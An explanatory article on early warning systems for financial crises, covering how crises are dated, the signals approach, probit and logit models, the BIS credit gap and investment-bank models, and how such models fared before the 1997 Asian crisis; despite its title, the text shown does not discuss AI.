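# Early warning systems for financial crises, their record before 2008, and what it implies for monitoring AI

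## What is an early warning system for financial crises?

An early warning system (EWS) for financial crises is a procedure that turns current economic data into a warning, or a probability, that a crisis will begin within a stated period, typically the next year or two. The data are leading indicators, measurable quantities that tend to behave unusually before a crisis, such as falling foreign-exchange reserves or fast growth in bank credit. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, developed such systems from the 1990s onward, as did central banks, investment banks and university researchers. They hoped to gain time to act. A government that learns of a weakness a year ahead can make banks hold more capital or limit borrowing in foreign currency, but it is too late for either measure by the week of a bank run.

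Researchers distinguish three kinds of crisis. A currency crisis is a sudden large fall in a currency, or a heavy loss of reserves spent defending it. Thailand's began in July 1997, when the government devalued the baht. In a banking crisis, failures, runs or rescues affect much of a country's banking system. Indonesia had one from November 1997, and the state spent about 57% of GDP on it, according to *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026). In a sovereign debt crisis, a government stops paying its creditors or renegotiates what it owes them. Mexico suspended payments in August 1982, at the start of a debt crisis that lasted most of the decade. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) found that currency and debt crises tend to coincide with banking crises or follow them.

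### Deciding what counts as a crisis

Economists fit these models to past crises, so someone must first identify which countries had a crisis and when it started. Under the rule that Laeven and Valencia used in 2018, a currency crisis occurs when a currency loses at least 30% against the dollar within a year and the rate of loss exceeds the previous year's by at least ten percentage points. Anyone can apply this rule to any country, but it dates some crises late. It puts Thailand's in 1998, although Thailand devalued in July 1997, and Mexico's in 1995, although the worst of the attack on the peso came in late December 1994.

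Sharma (1999), in *The Challenge of Predicting Economic Crises*, had already pointed out that defining a crisis by depreciation alone also leaves out attacks on a currency that the central bank fought off by raising interest rates or selling reserves. Most researchers therefore used an index that combines changes in the exchange rate, reserves and, where data exist, short-term interest rates. Even this index can miss an attack if the government responds with capital controls.

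Banks are harder still. The health of a bank depends on the quality of its loans, and figures on bad loans are often late or unreliable, so researchers date banking crises by visible events such as closures, takeovers and government support. Laeven and Valencia require clear distress in the banking system together with a significant response from the government. They count a response as significant if it includes at least three of six measures:

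- deposit freezes or bank holidays
- significant nationalisations
- restructuring costs of at least 3% of GDP
- emergency lending of at least 5% of deposits and foreign liabilities
- significant guarantees of bank debts
- asset purchases of at least 5% of GDP

Very heavy losses can qualify as a crisis on their own, for instance when banks holding a fifth of the system's assets close. The two economists acknowledge that the thresholds are a matter of judgement. Their list for 1970 to 2025 has 164 crises, including borderline cases.

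Whether an episode counts as a crisis can depend on one of those thresholds. In March 2023 Credit Suisse, which held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets, failed, and the Swiss National Bank supplied 168 billion francs of emergency liquidity, about a fifth of Swiss GDP. Laeven and Valencia leave this episode out because the support came to 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just under their 5% threshold, and the authorities resolved the bank quickly, with no restructuring outlays. They also leave out the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in the United States that month, because early intervention kept the run from spreading. If a model had flagged Switzerland in 2022, its warning would therefore count as a false alarm.

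Other lists define crises differently. *Early Warning Systems for Banking Crises* (Davis and Karim, 2020) describes an influential list by the economists Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, which counts an episode as a crisis if the rescue cost more than 2% of GDP. Lists with looser criteria like this include more crises, and more of them are local problems that never threatened the whole system. Dates can differ even within one list. Laeven and Valencia's tables start Ghana's latest crisis in 2015 in one place and in 2017 in another, which may be a mistake. Dates matter because an economist who uses the wrong start date may miss a real relation between an indicator and crises, or find one that does not exist.

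### From indicator to alarm

Once the list of crises exists, the system's designers choose a threshold, the value of an indicator above which the system issues a warning. For an indicator that falls before crises, such as reserves, the system warns when the fall is large enough. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) treated an indicator crossing its threshold as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months, which is the warning period. Other models combine several indicators into one probability of crisis, but a user who wants a yes or a no still needs a threshold to decide whether a probability of, say, 22% is high enough to act on.

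The warning period is long because early warning systems have a better chance of identifying countries where a crisis could happen than of predicting the month it will start. Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa (2009) argued in *Anticipating the Next Crisis* that nearly every crisis combines an underlying vulnerability, such as a credit bubble or too much short-term foreign debt, with a trigger, which can be almost anything from political turmoil to trouble in a neighbouring country. Nobody can forecast the trigger, but the vulnerability builds up over months or years and shows up in the data.

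An early warning system can fail in two ways. It can give a false alarm, which is a warning that isn't followed by a crisis within the warning period, or it can miss a crisis by giving no warning beforehand.

How much anyone can trust an alarm depends heavily on how rare crises are. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) come just before a crisis. That is a realistic order of magnitude, since a chart in Finance & Development (2009), the IMF's magazine, shows crises in a few percent of country-years between 1972 and 2007. Now suppose a model flags 35 of those 50, along with 15% of the 950 calm years. It catches 70% of the crises and correctly leaves 85% of the calm years unflagged. However, it also raises about 143 false alarms, so only 35 of its 178 alarms, or about one in five, are right.

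The general formula is short. Let *p* be the share of country-years that precede a crisis, *h* the share of those that the model flags, and *f* the share of calm years that it flags. Then

share of alarms that are right = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.05, *h* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.15, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.035 / 0.1775, or just under 0.20. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same *h*, the model could flag no more than about 3.7% of calm years. If 200 of the 1,000 country-years preceded a crisis, 140 of the same model's 260 alarms would be correct, or more than half, so success rates are hard to compare between samples with different shares of crises. At the original *p*, about four in five alarms are wrong, but an alarm still raises the chance of a crisis from 5% to about 20%, and the absence of one lowers it to under 2%.

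Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows are invented to show a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Threshold | Crises caught (of 50) | Crises missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 30 | 38 | 34% |
| Middle | 35 | 15 | 143 | 20% |
| Loose | 45 | 5 | 285 | 14% |

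Going from strict to middle catches 15 more crises at the price of 105 more false alarms, or seven for each crisis. Going on to loose catches ten more, at about fourteen false alarms each. Somebody who thinks a missed crisis ten times as costly as a false alarm should therefore stop at the middle row, and somebody who puts the ratio at twenty should accept the loose threshold with its 285 false alarms. (This assumes that a warning leads to action and that the action works, which is a lot to assume.)

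The harm from a missed crisis or a false alarm is hard to measure. Laeven and Valencia estimate that in high-income countries, the median loss of output over the first four years of a banking crisis is about 32% of one year's GDP, though they caution that other shocks account for some of it. A false alarm does much less harm, but a government may restrain lending and make banks hold extra capital unnecessarily, and officials may take the next warning less seriously. Davis and Karim observe that a policymaker who wants above all to prevent any crisis will tolerate many false alarms. A finance minister facing an election might well tolerate fewer, even with the same model and data.

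### Testing a model on crises it has not seen

Economists can test a model on the data they used to build it, which is an in-sample test, or on other data, which is an out-of-sample test. Only the second resembles forecasting. In *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* (2000), for example, Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart chose their indicators and thresholds using data from 1970 to 1995, then tested the model on data from January 1996 to the end of 1997, which included the start of the Asian crisis. Models can do much worse out-of-sample. In *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises* (2000), Berg and Pattillo reported that the best of four models caught half of the crises in-sample and a third out-of-sample.

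Part of the explanation is that new crises have new causes. Another part is that there are few crises to study. When researchers test dozens of indicators against so few crises, some indicators will match the past by luck. Using monthly instead of annual figures does not help much, as Sharma explained, because it adds observations but no crises. Researchers therefore pool data from many countries and decades, and must then assume that the same warning signs mean the same thing in all of them.

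Hindsight can also affect which indicators a model includes. Berg and Pattillo describe a five-indicator model that gave relatively strong warnings for South Korea, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia before 1997. One of the five, the ratio of short-term foreign debt to reserves, mattered most for South Korea and Indonesia, but economists had come to favour it largely because of the Asian crisis. The model's warnings are therefore weak evidence that anyone could have issued them at the time. In an earlier article, *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), Berg and Pattillo asked the stricter question of how well models already available in late 1996 would have prepared their users for what came next.

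### From Mexico and Asia to 2007–09

Two crises created most of the demand for these systems. The first was in Mexico, where GDP fell by 6% in 1995 after the peso collapsed in December 1994. It was the country's deepest recession in 60 years. The second was the Asian crisis. In May 1997, forecasters expected Indonesia's economy to grow by 7.5% in 1998 and Thailand's by 7%, but the two economies shrank by 13.7% and 8%.

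Credit ratings and interest-rate spreads, which investors already watched, gave little warning of the Asian crisis. According to *Assessing Financial Vulnerability*, the two largest rating agencies made almost no downgrades of the worst-hit countries in the 18 months before the crisis, and one study found that spreads for Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines were flat or falling. The book gives two explanations. First, investors may have expected a rescue, in which case the interest rate on a loan reflected the rescuer's creditworthiness rather than the borrower's. Second, official figures were misleading. Thailand had committed reserves in forward currency contracts, and South Korea had lent some of its reserves to commercial banks, so both had less to spend than their published figures showed. A statistical model can partly avoid the first problem because it need not rely on market prices,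 but it doesn't avoid the second if it uses the same official figures.

From 1999, IMF staff tracked several models of currency crisis (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2004, *Assessing Early Warning Systems*). The early models focused on emerging economies and sudden reversals of foreign capital. Those were the main crises of the 1990s, and Ghosh and colleagues noted that they were also the ones likely to lead a country to borrow from the IMF.

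The next great crisis began in the banking systems of rich countries. In the early 2000s American lenders made large numbers of subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. Through securitisation, banks bundled these loans into securities and sold them to investors around the world. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, nobody could be sure which institutions held the losses, and from August 2007 banks became reluctant to lend to one another. Investment banks and securitisation vehicles, which had borrowed heavily under light regulation, turned what Ghosh and colleagues called a relatively minor problem into the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Banks almost stopped lending to one another, and governments in the United States and Europe responded with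 guarantees and public money. Laeven and Valencia date the crisis from September 2007 in the United Kingdom, from December 2007 in the United States and from 2008 in 22 other countries, some of them borderline cases.

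## How did the models before 2008 turn indicators into warnings?

Every model needed a list of indicators, a rule for combining them and a threshold. The indicators came mostly from theory, which economists revised each time a crisis broke out that it could not explain.

### Three theories of why crises happen

In the oldest theory, which the economist Paul Krugman published in 1979, unsustainable policy causes the crisis. A government promises to exchange its currency for dollars at a fixed rate, but it also prints money to cover a budget deficit. People swap some of the new money for dollars, and the central bank's reserves shrink. Suppose the central bank has $20 billion left and loses $1 billion a month. The fixed rate will fail in less than 20 months, because people can see that the reserves will run out and will exchange their currency before then.

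*Leading indicators of balance-of-payments crises* (Chui, 2002), a review for the Bank of England, explains the timing of speculative attacks with the shadow exchange rate, the rate that would prevail if the government stopped defending its currency. A speculator who buys up the reserves would lose money while the shadow rate is stronger than the fixed rate, but would profit once it is weaker. Speculators therefore attack when the two rates are equal, and they take all the remaining reserves at once. If this theory is right, budget deficits, fast growth in money and credit, falling reserves and a worsening trade balance should all come before a crisis. The theory fits the collapses in Argentina, Brazil and Chile in the late 1970s and 1980s well.

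Weak public finances and reckless credit growth could not explain all of the speculative attacks in 1992 and 1993 on currencies in the Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied European currencies together. A second group of models treats a crisis as a self-fulfilling attack. The government could defend its currency, but it has to weigh the cost, and interest rates and unemployment had already risen across Europe after German unification. When investors expect a devaluation, they demand still higher interest rates, which make the defence more expensive and may persuade the government to give up. The same currency would survive if investors didn't expect a devaluation. Self-fulfilling attacks threaten only countries with economies of middling strength, because very strong economies can resist any attack and very weak ones see their currencies fall without one. Because an attack depends on what investors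 expect, this theory gives another reason why indicators identify vulnerable countries better than they predict dates.

The Asian crisis of 1997 led to a third group of models. Most of the governments involved had no large deficits, and inflation and unemployment were low, so economists looked at banks and companies. Some argued that lending boomed and asset prices rose because foreign lenders counted on governments to rescue well-connected banks, and that the banks failed when prices fell. Others emphasised that banks had borrowed abroad for short periods to finance long-term projects. Even a sound bank can fail if all its lenders want their money back at once. In these models, the warning signs were credit growth, share and property prices, and short-term foreign debt.

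Most model-builders, Chui observes, tested indicators from all three theories and kept those that the data supported. They had many to choose from, since the studies that Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart surveyed before building their own model had used 46 variables.

### The signals approach

Kaminsky and colleagues looked at each indicator separately. They dated currency crises with a monthly index like the one described earlier, but left out interest rates and weighted the exchange rate and reserves so that the two varied equally. A crisis began when the index exceeded its average by more than three standard deviations. They treated periods of very high inflation separately because the huge depreciations of those years would otherwise have made ordinary crises look small.

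They then chose 15 monthly indicators, which Berg and Pattillo list in full:

- foreign trade: exports, imports, the terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) and the real exchange rate, which adjusts for prices at home and abroad
- money and reserves: foreign-exchange reserves, the ratio of broad money (cash plus most bank deposits) to reserves, the money multiplier, and money in excess of estimated demand
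- banks and interest rates: domestic credit relative to GDP, bank deposits, the real interest rate, its difference from foreign rates, and the ratio of lending rates to deposit rates
- the wider economy: output and share prices

Most of these enter the model as a percentage change over the past year. The real exchange rate enters as its deviation from trend, because a currency that has become expensive relative to its own past may be due for a fall. The published version of the model added a sixteenth indicator, the start of a banking crisis, because banking trouble often comes before an attack on the currency.

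The thresholds are percentiles. If the threshold for credit growth is the 90th percentile, the indicator gives a signal whenever a country's credit growth is among the highest 10% of values in its history. The percentile is the same for every country, but the growth rate at that percentile differs, so 15% growth might trigger a signal in a country where lending usually grows slowly but not in one with high inflation.

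To choose the percentile, the three economists sorted all the months in their sample into four groups:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

A signal in group A is a good one and a signal in group B is noise. The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm months wrongly flagged, divided by the share of pre-crisis months rightly flagged:

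noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

The best threshold is the one with the lowest ratio. An invented indicator might have 1,000 months of data, of which 200 fall within the two years before a crisis and 800 do not.

| Threshold | A | B | C | D | Pre-crisis months flagged | Calm months flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 80 | 120 | 120 | 680 | 40% | 15% | 0.38 |
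| 90th percentile | 50 | 50 | 150 | 750 | 25% | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 95th percentile | 22 | 28 | 178 | 772 | 11% | 3.5% | 0.32 |

The rule selects the 90th percentile. The numbers of pre-crisis and calm months don't depend on the threshold, so minimising the ratio also minimises B/A, the number of bad signals for each good one.

A ratio below one means that a crisis is more likely after a signal than at other times. The reason is clear from the formula given earlier for the share of alarms that are right. If *p* is the share of months that precede a crisis and *N* is the noise-to-signal ratio, then

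share of signals that are right = *p* / (*p* + *N*(1 − *p*))

When *N* = 1, the result is *p*, so the signal adds no information. In the example, *p* is 0.20 and *N* is 0.25, so half of the signals are right.

The rule gives little weight to missed crises. In the example, it selects the 90th percentile, which flags only 25% of the pre-crisis months, over the 80th, which flags 40%. The same problem affects the ranking of indicators. When the economist Edison re-estimated the model with more countries and indicators, the real exchange rate ranked first by noise-to-signal ratio because it rarely gave a false signal. But it gave no signal before many crises and, Chui reports, ranked only fifteenth by the share of crises it called correctly.

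*Early Warning System* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000) applied the method to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises in 25 countries. The table gives some of the results. The "called" columns count crises, not months.

| Indicator | Currency crises: ratio | Currency crises: called | Banking crises: ratio | Banking crises: called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.22 | 58% | 0.35 | 52% |
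| Share prices | 0.46 | 66% | 0.46 | 76% |
| Exports | 0.51 | 80% | 0.68 | 79% |
| Broad money / reserves | 0.51 | 75% | 0.84 | 72% |
| Output | 0.57 | 71% | 0.54 | 90% |
| Money multiplier | 0.59 | 72% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Real interest rate | 0.77 | 89% | 0.68 | 96% |
| Imports | 0.87 | 59% | 1.75 | 64% |
| Bank deposits | 1.32 | 43% | 0.73 | 64% |

An overvalued currency was the best single sign of either kind of crisis. Some of the other rankings were less reliable. Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the original model on 23 countries and found only eight useful indicators. Share prices, which ranked second in the table above, had a ratio of 1.59 in their version, so they signalled more often in calm months than before crises. Revised data and differences in the sample may explain part of the gap, but an indicator that stops being useful when someone re-estimates the model is a weak basis for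 a warning.

The 24-month window also delays the use of new data. In April 1997, nobody could know yet whether the months since April 1995 were pre-crisis months, so anyone estimating the thresholds just before Thailand's devaluation had to leave out the latest two years of data.

Fifteen separate signals are hard to act on, so Kaminsky later combined them into a composite index. It adds up the indicators that are signalling in a given month, each weighted by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio:

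*I* = *S*₁/*N*₁ + *S*₂/*N*₂ + … + *S*ₙ/*N*ₙ

Here *S* is 1 if the indicator gives a signal and 0 if it doesn't. In the original estimates the ratio was 0.19 for the real exchange rate and 0.42 for exports, so a signal from both adds 5.3 + 2.4 = 7.7 to the index. Signals from the real interest rate, the terms of trade and domestic credit together add only 4.2. Kaminsky turned the index into a probability by counting how often a crisis followed within 24 months when the index was in a given range. In Edison's version the index reached a maximum of 27.1, but the highest probability was 50%, for values above 12.

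### Probit and logit models

The signals approach ignores how far an indicator is beyond its threshold. Credit growth in the 91st percentile counts as much as credit growth in the 99th. Regression models use the actual values and weigh all the indicators together:

P(crisis) = *F*(*z*), where *z* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ

The *x*'s are the indicators and the β's are their weights. The function *F* turns the score *z*, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. In a logit model, *F*(*z*) = *e*^*z* / (1 + *e*^*z*). In a probit model, *F* is the cumulative normal distribution. The two models give similar results except at extreme values, and economists have no strong reason to prefer either.

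Because *F* is a curve, the effect of one indicator depends on the others. In a logit model, the probability of a crisis rises from 5% to 12% when the score rises from −3 to −2, but from 12% to 27% when the score rises from −2 to −1. The same loss of reserves therefore raises the risk more in a country that already has other problems.

A computer finds the weights by maximum likelihood, which means that it searches for the values that make the actual record of crises and calm periods most probable. With *y* = 1 for an observation that precedes a crisis and *y* = 0 for any other, it maximises

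Σ [*y* ln *F*(*z*) + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *F*(*z*))]

Confident mistakes lower this total sharply. A crisis that the model gave a 2% probability lowers it by 3.9, compared with only 0.7 for a crisis it gave 50%.

*Currency crashes in emerging markets* (Frankel and Rose, 1996) used a probit model on 105 developing countries from 1971 to 1992. Frankel and Rose defined a crash almost as Laeven and Valencia later did, but the currency had to fall by at least 25% instead of 30%. They excluded failed attacks because most of these countries had no market interest rates and changes in reserves are a poor guide to what a central bank is doing. They had 117 crashes after removing those that came within three years of another, but missing data left only about 70 for the regressions.

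They were especially interested in the make-up of a country's foreign debt, for which data were available only once a year. They reasoned that foreign direct investment should be safer than loans, because a bank can refuse to renew a loan but a multinational company can't quickly move a factory. Seven of their 16 variables describe the make-up of the debt. The others cover the country's total debt, reserves, current account (roughly, the trade balance plus income from abroad), overvaluation, budget, credit and growth, as well as interest rates and growth in rich countries.

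When the model used each year's data to predict crashes in the next, the risk was higher in countries with little direct investment, low reserves, fast credit growth or an overvalued currency. A rise of one percentage point in foreign interest rates added about 0.8 points to the probability of a crash. Budget and current account deficits had no clear effect, which fit poorly with the theory that unsustainable policy causes crashes. Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the model with data up to 1996, leaving out very small and very poor countries, and found that a current account deficit did raise the risk.

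Their version also shows why users of these models rarely wait for a probability above 50%. Of 464 country-years, 60 were crash years. With a cutoff of 50%, the model flagged 16 country-years, of which 10 were crashes, so it missed five crashes in six even on the data used to build it. With a cutoff of 25%, it flagged 57, of which 26 were crashes.

Economists in the IMF's Developing Country Studies Division built their own probit model, the DCSD model. It kept the 24-month horizon of the signals approach but used only five indicators: the real exchange rate, the current account deficit relative to GDP, export growth, the change in reserves, and short-term foreign debt relative to reserves. The last indicator came from the theory of illiquidity. If the ratio exceeds 100% and foreign lenders refuse to renew their loans, the country's reserves cannot cover the debt that falls due. In mid-1997,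 according to Goldstein and colleagues, the ratio was 300% in South Korea, 160% in Indonesia and 107% in Thailand. Malaysia also had a crisis, although its ratio was only 55%.

The IMF considered such models together with other evidence rather than acting on them mechanically. *International Financial Crises* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the models as one of six parts of a quarterly assessment of emerging economies that the IMF began in 2001. The other parts included the IMF's economic forecasts and the knowledge of its country specialists.

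### Asking who is vulnerable, and leaving out when

After Mexico devalued in December 1994, investors pulled money out of emerging markets around the world. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco (1996) asked why some countries then suffered badly and others hardly at all, a narrower question that left aside when crises happen.

They compared 20 countries over the same few months. Their measure of how badly each country suffered, IND, adds its loss of reserves to the fall in its currency. They explained it with two main variables. RER measures how far the currency had depreciated in real terms since the late 1980s, so a low value suggests overvaluation. LB is the growth of bank lending to the private sector from 1990 to 1994, a stand-in for weak banks, since banks that expand quickly tend to make bad loans. Berg and Pattillo give the equation as

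IND = β₁ + β₂RER + β₃LB + β₄(RER × LR) + β₅(LB × LR) + β₆(RER × WF) + β₇(LB × WF) + ε

LR equals 1 for countries whose reserves are low relative to their money supply and 0 for the rest. WF equals 1 for countries with weak fundamentals, judged by the same exchange-rate and lending data. The error term ε covers everything else.

The multiplied terms let the effect of a lending boom depend on a country's reserves and fundamentals, as the theory says it should. A country with plenty of reserves can pay out everyone who wants to leave. One with low reserves but sound banks can raise interest rates to keep investors in. One with low reserves and weak fundamentals can do neither, and investors who know this have good reason to leave first. A lending boom should therefore matter only in the last case, where its total effect is β₃ + β₅ + β₇. The three economists found that this sum was positive and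 that β₃ + β₅, the effect in countries with low reserves but strong fundamentals, was close to zero.

The model can rank countries by how hard a shock would hit them, but it does not estimate how likely a shock is. It also estimates seven coefficients from only 20 observations. When Berg and Pattillo added three countries, the share of variation the equation explained fell from 66% to 44%.

### Models of banking crises

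Banking crises were harder to model, partly because there were fewer of them. Goldstein and colleagues found that a signal from the real exchange rate raised the probability of a currency crisis by 35 percentage points, but no monthly indicator raised the probability of a banking crisis by more than about 14 points.

The best-known model was Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's 1998 logit. It has the same form as the logit above but predicts banking crises instead of currency crises. In *Could Early Warning Systems Have Helped to Predict the Sub Prime Crisis?*, Davis and Karim list its criteria for a crisis. One is the cost of a rescue. An episode also qualifies if bad loans exceed 10% of the banking system's assets, if the state nationalises banks on a large scale, or if there are extensive runs or emergency measures.

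Davis and Karim estimated a model of this type with 12 variables. Some describe shocks that make it harder for borrowers to repay, such as slow growth, high real interest rates, a fall in the terms of trade or a depreciation. Others describe the banks, such as credit growth and the share of their assets that is liquid. Another is whether the country has deposit insurance, which may prevent runs but may also encourage banks to take risks, because depositors stop caring what their bank does with the money.

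Researchers disagreed about which of these variables mattered. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found that credit growth helped predict banking crises and that budget deficits did not. At around the same time, Eichengreen and Rose found the opposite on both points. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that economists would have to look beyond national statistics, and cited Rojas-Suarez's work on individual banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. In those countries, a bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, the measure regulators relied on most, identified only 7% of the banks that got into trouble. The interest rate a bank paid on deposits identified 80%, presumably because weak banks had to pay more to attract money.

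A binary tree combines the indicators differently. It starts with all country-years in one group and splits them in two at some value of one indicator, such as GDP growth of 4%. It then splits each group again, perhaps by a different indicator, and continues until further splits no longer help. A computer chooses each split by trying every value of every indicator and keeping the one that best separates crises from calm years. The Gini measure, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2*q*(1 − *q*) when both kinds of error count equally, where *q* is the share of crises in the group.

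Suppose that 50 of 1,000 country-years are crises, so the measure starts at 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Splitting by growth gives one group of 400 with 40 crises and another of 600 with 10. The average for the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.092. Splitting by inflation gives a group of 200 with 35 crises and one of 800 with 15, and the average is 0.087. The computer would therefore split by inflation first. (The numbers are invented.)

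A tree can pick up combinations that a logit misses unless someone thinks to include them, such as fast credit growth that is dangerous only when the economy is growing slowly. But searching through every value of every indicator will also find splits that are accidents of the sample. Economists had used trees for currency crises by 2002 and for sovereign debt crises by 2003, but the first application to banking crises that Davis and Karim knew of dates from 2008.

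### The credit gap

Most of these models measured credit by its growth over a single year. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, argued in 2002 that one year is too short, because financial weaknesses build up over several years. Five years of moderately fast lending may be more dangerous than one year of fast lending.

They proposed the credit gap, which is the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. If credit is 105% of GDP and the trend is 99%, the gap is six percentage points. The trend comes from a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method for drawing a smooth line through uneven data. If *y* is the actual ratio in each year and τ is the trend, the filter chooses the values of τ that minimise

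Σ (*y*ₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum keeps the trend close to the data. The second penalises changes in the trend's slope, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ were zero, the trend would follow the data exactly and there would never be a gap. As λ grows, the trend approaches a straight line.

The BIS economists recalculated the trend for every year using only data up to that year. A trend drawn through the whole period would have reflected the later bust, which nobody could have known about during the boom. As a side effect, a boom that lasts long enough starts to pull the trend up, which narrows the gap between the indicator and its trend.

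They tested the gap on 34 countries, including rich ones, with 38 crises between 1970 and 1999. They borrowed the noise-to-signal ratio but also considered how many crises the gap caught. For crises within a year, the ratio was lowest, at 0.18, with a threshold of nine or ten points, but the gap then caught fewer than half of the crises. They preferred a threshold of about four points, which caught 79% with a ratio of 0.24.

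The theory behind the credit gap is that higher asset prices give borrowers more collateral, and the extra borrowing raises prices further. The BIS economists therefore also tried a rule that triggered a warning only if the credit gap exceeded four points and share prices were at least 40% above trend. False alarms fell from about 18% of calm years to about 5%, but the share of crises caught also fell, to 42%. The economists would have preferred to use property prices instead of share prices, but few countries had figures that went back far enough.

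### Investment banks and shorter horizons

By the late 1990s investment banks had models too. *Macroeconomic and Financial Market Developments* lists GS-Watch, which Ades, Masih and Tenengauzer built for Goldman Sachs in 1998; Credit Suisse First Boston's Emerging Markets Risk Indicator; and Deutsche Bank's Alarm Clock, by Garber, Lumsdaine and Longato. These models forecast crises three months ahead or less. Investors need less notice than governments because they can sell a currency in an afternoon, and they lose interest income if they sell too early.

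The banks' definitions of a crisis also suited investors. The research behind Credit Suisse's indicator counted currency falls of 5%, 10% or 15%, and one version counted only the part of a fall that higher interest rates had not offset. An investor who earns 2% a month more in pesos than in dollars loses nothing if the peso falls by slightly less than 2% that month.

GS-Watch combined the two main methods by turning most of its indicators into signals and then entering those signals in a logit. It set the thresholds for the signals by fitting one equation to quiet periods and another to turbulent ones, and placing the boundary between them where the two equations together fitted the data best.

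Over such short periods, investors' mood may matter more than slow-moving economic data. GS-Watch therefore included the pressure on other countries' currencies, with more weight on countries whose past troubles had coincided with those of the country being assessed. Chui explains that a similar model at JP Morgan counted recent crises in the same currency bloc and estimated investors' appetite for risk from how closely returns followed risk across markets. These variables reflect the theory of self-fulfilling attacks, in which investors' fear of a crisis helps cause it.

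The table compares the main models.

| Model | What it predicts | Horizon | Indicators | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals approach (Kaminsky and colleagues) | Currency crisis | 24 months | 15 monthly indicators, each judged separately | Percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio |
| Probit (Frankel and Rose) | Currency fall of at least 25% | One year | 16 annual variables, seven on the make-up of foreign debt | Cutoff probability |
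| DCSD model (IMF) | Currency crisis | 24 months | Five, including short-term debt / reserves | Cutoff probability |
| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco | Severity of an attack | None | Overvaluation, lending boom, reserves | None; ranks countries |
| Logit of Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache | Banking crisis | Annual data | Growth, interest rates, credit and others | Cutoff probability |
| Credit gap (BIS) | Banking crisis | One to three years | Credit / GDP, alone or with share prices | 4 points; share prices 40% above trend |
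| Investment-bank models | Sharp currency fall | Three months or less | Economic data plus contagion or market mood | Cutoff probability |

The models' probabilities are hard to compare because they cover different periods. If the chance of a crisis is 1.5% in every month, the chance of at least one crisis in 24 months is 1 − 0.985²⁴, or about 30%. An investment bank that reported 1.5% for the coming month and an IMF economist who reported 30% for the coming two years could therefore agree about a country's risk, even though 30% sounds more alarming.

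## How well did the models forecast, up to and including 2007?

A model that fits past crises can still fail to predict the next one. The Asian crisis of 1997 was the first large test, because three of the models described above existed by the end of 1996: the signals approach, Frankel and Rose's probit model, and Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's regression.

### The Asian crisis

Berg and Pattillo took the position of a forecaster in late 1996. They reproduced each model as closely as they could, re-estimated it with data from before the crisis, and compared its forecasts with what happened.

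For the signals approach, they calculated a probability of crisis for 23 countries in each month from May 1995 to December 1996, making 460 forecasts. A crisis followed within 24 months in 122 of those cases. The table shows the results for two thresholds, and for a version of the model with two more indicators: the current account deficit relative to GDP and the level of broad money relative to reserves. Economists already considered both good indicators before 1997.

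| Version and threshold | Warnings | Right | False alarms | Pre-crisis months flagged | Chance of crisis without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50% | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4% | 26% |
| Original, 25% | 83 | 31 | 52 | 25% | 24% |
| Two more indicators, 25% | 98 | 39 | 59 | 32% | 23% |

The model issued almost no warnings at a threshold of 50%. At 25%, it missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months, and 63% of its warnings were false. The warnings still carried some information, since a crisis followed 37% of them but only 27% of all months. The noise-to-signal ratio works out to about 0.61.

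Berg and Pattillo calculated that uninformative warnings would produce a result this good only about once in 70 trials. This figure probably overstates the evidence. The 122 pre-crisis months come from a few crises, and a country's score in one month is usually close to its score in the next, so the 460 forecasts amount to far fewer than 460 independent tests.

The model also ranked 23 countries by their risk of crisis. Its ranking for 1996 explained 28% of the variation in how hard they were hit in 1997, or 36% with the two extra indicators. However, the original version did badly on two of the three countries hit hardest. Thailand had the worst crisis and Indonesia the third worst, but the model ranked them 16th and 18th, and its probabilities for both stayed below 17% throughout 1996. It ranked South Korea, which had the second worst crisis, fourth. It gave the highest risk to the Philippines,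 which was hit eighth hardest. A user who trusted the ranking would have worried more about the Philippines and Brazil than about Thailand, where the crisis began.

The other two models did no better than guesswork. Frankel and Rose define a crash using annual data, and the Asian currencies fell so late in 1997 that none met the definition for that year. Berg and Pattillo therefore compared the probabilities from Frankel and Rose's model with the size of each country's depreciation. The forecasts explained 11% of the variation in the ranking of 13 countries, which could easily be luck.

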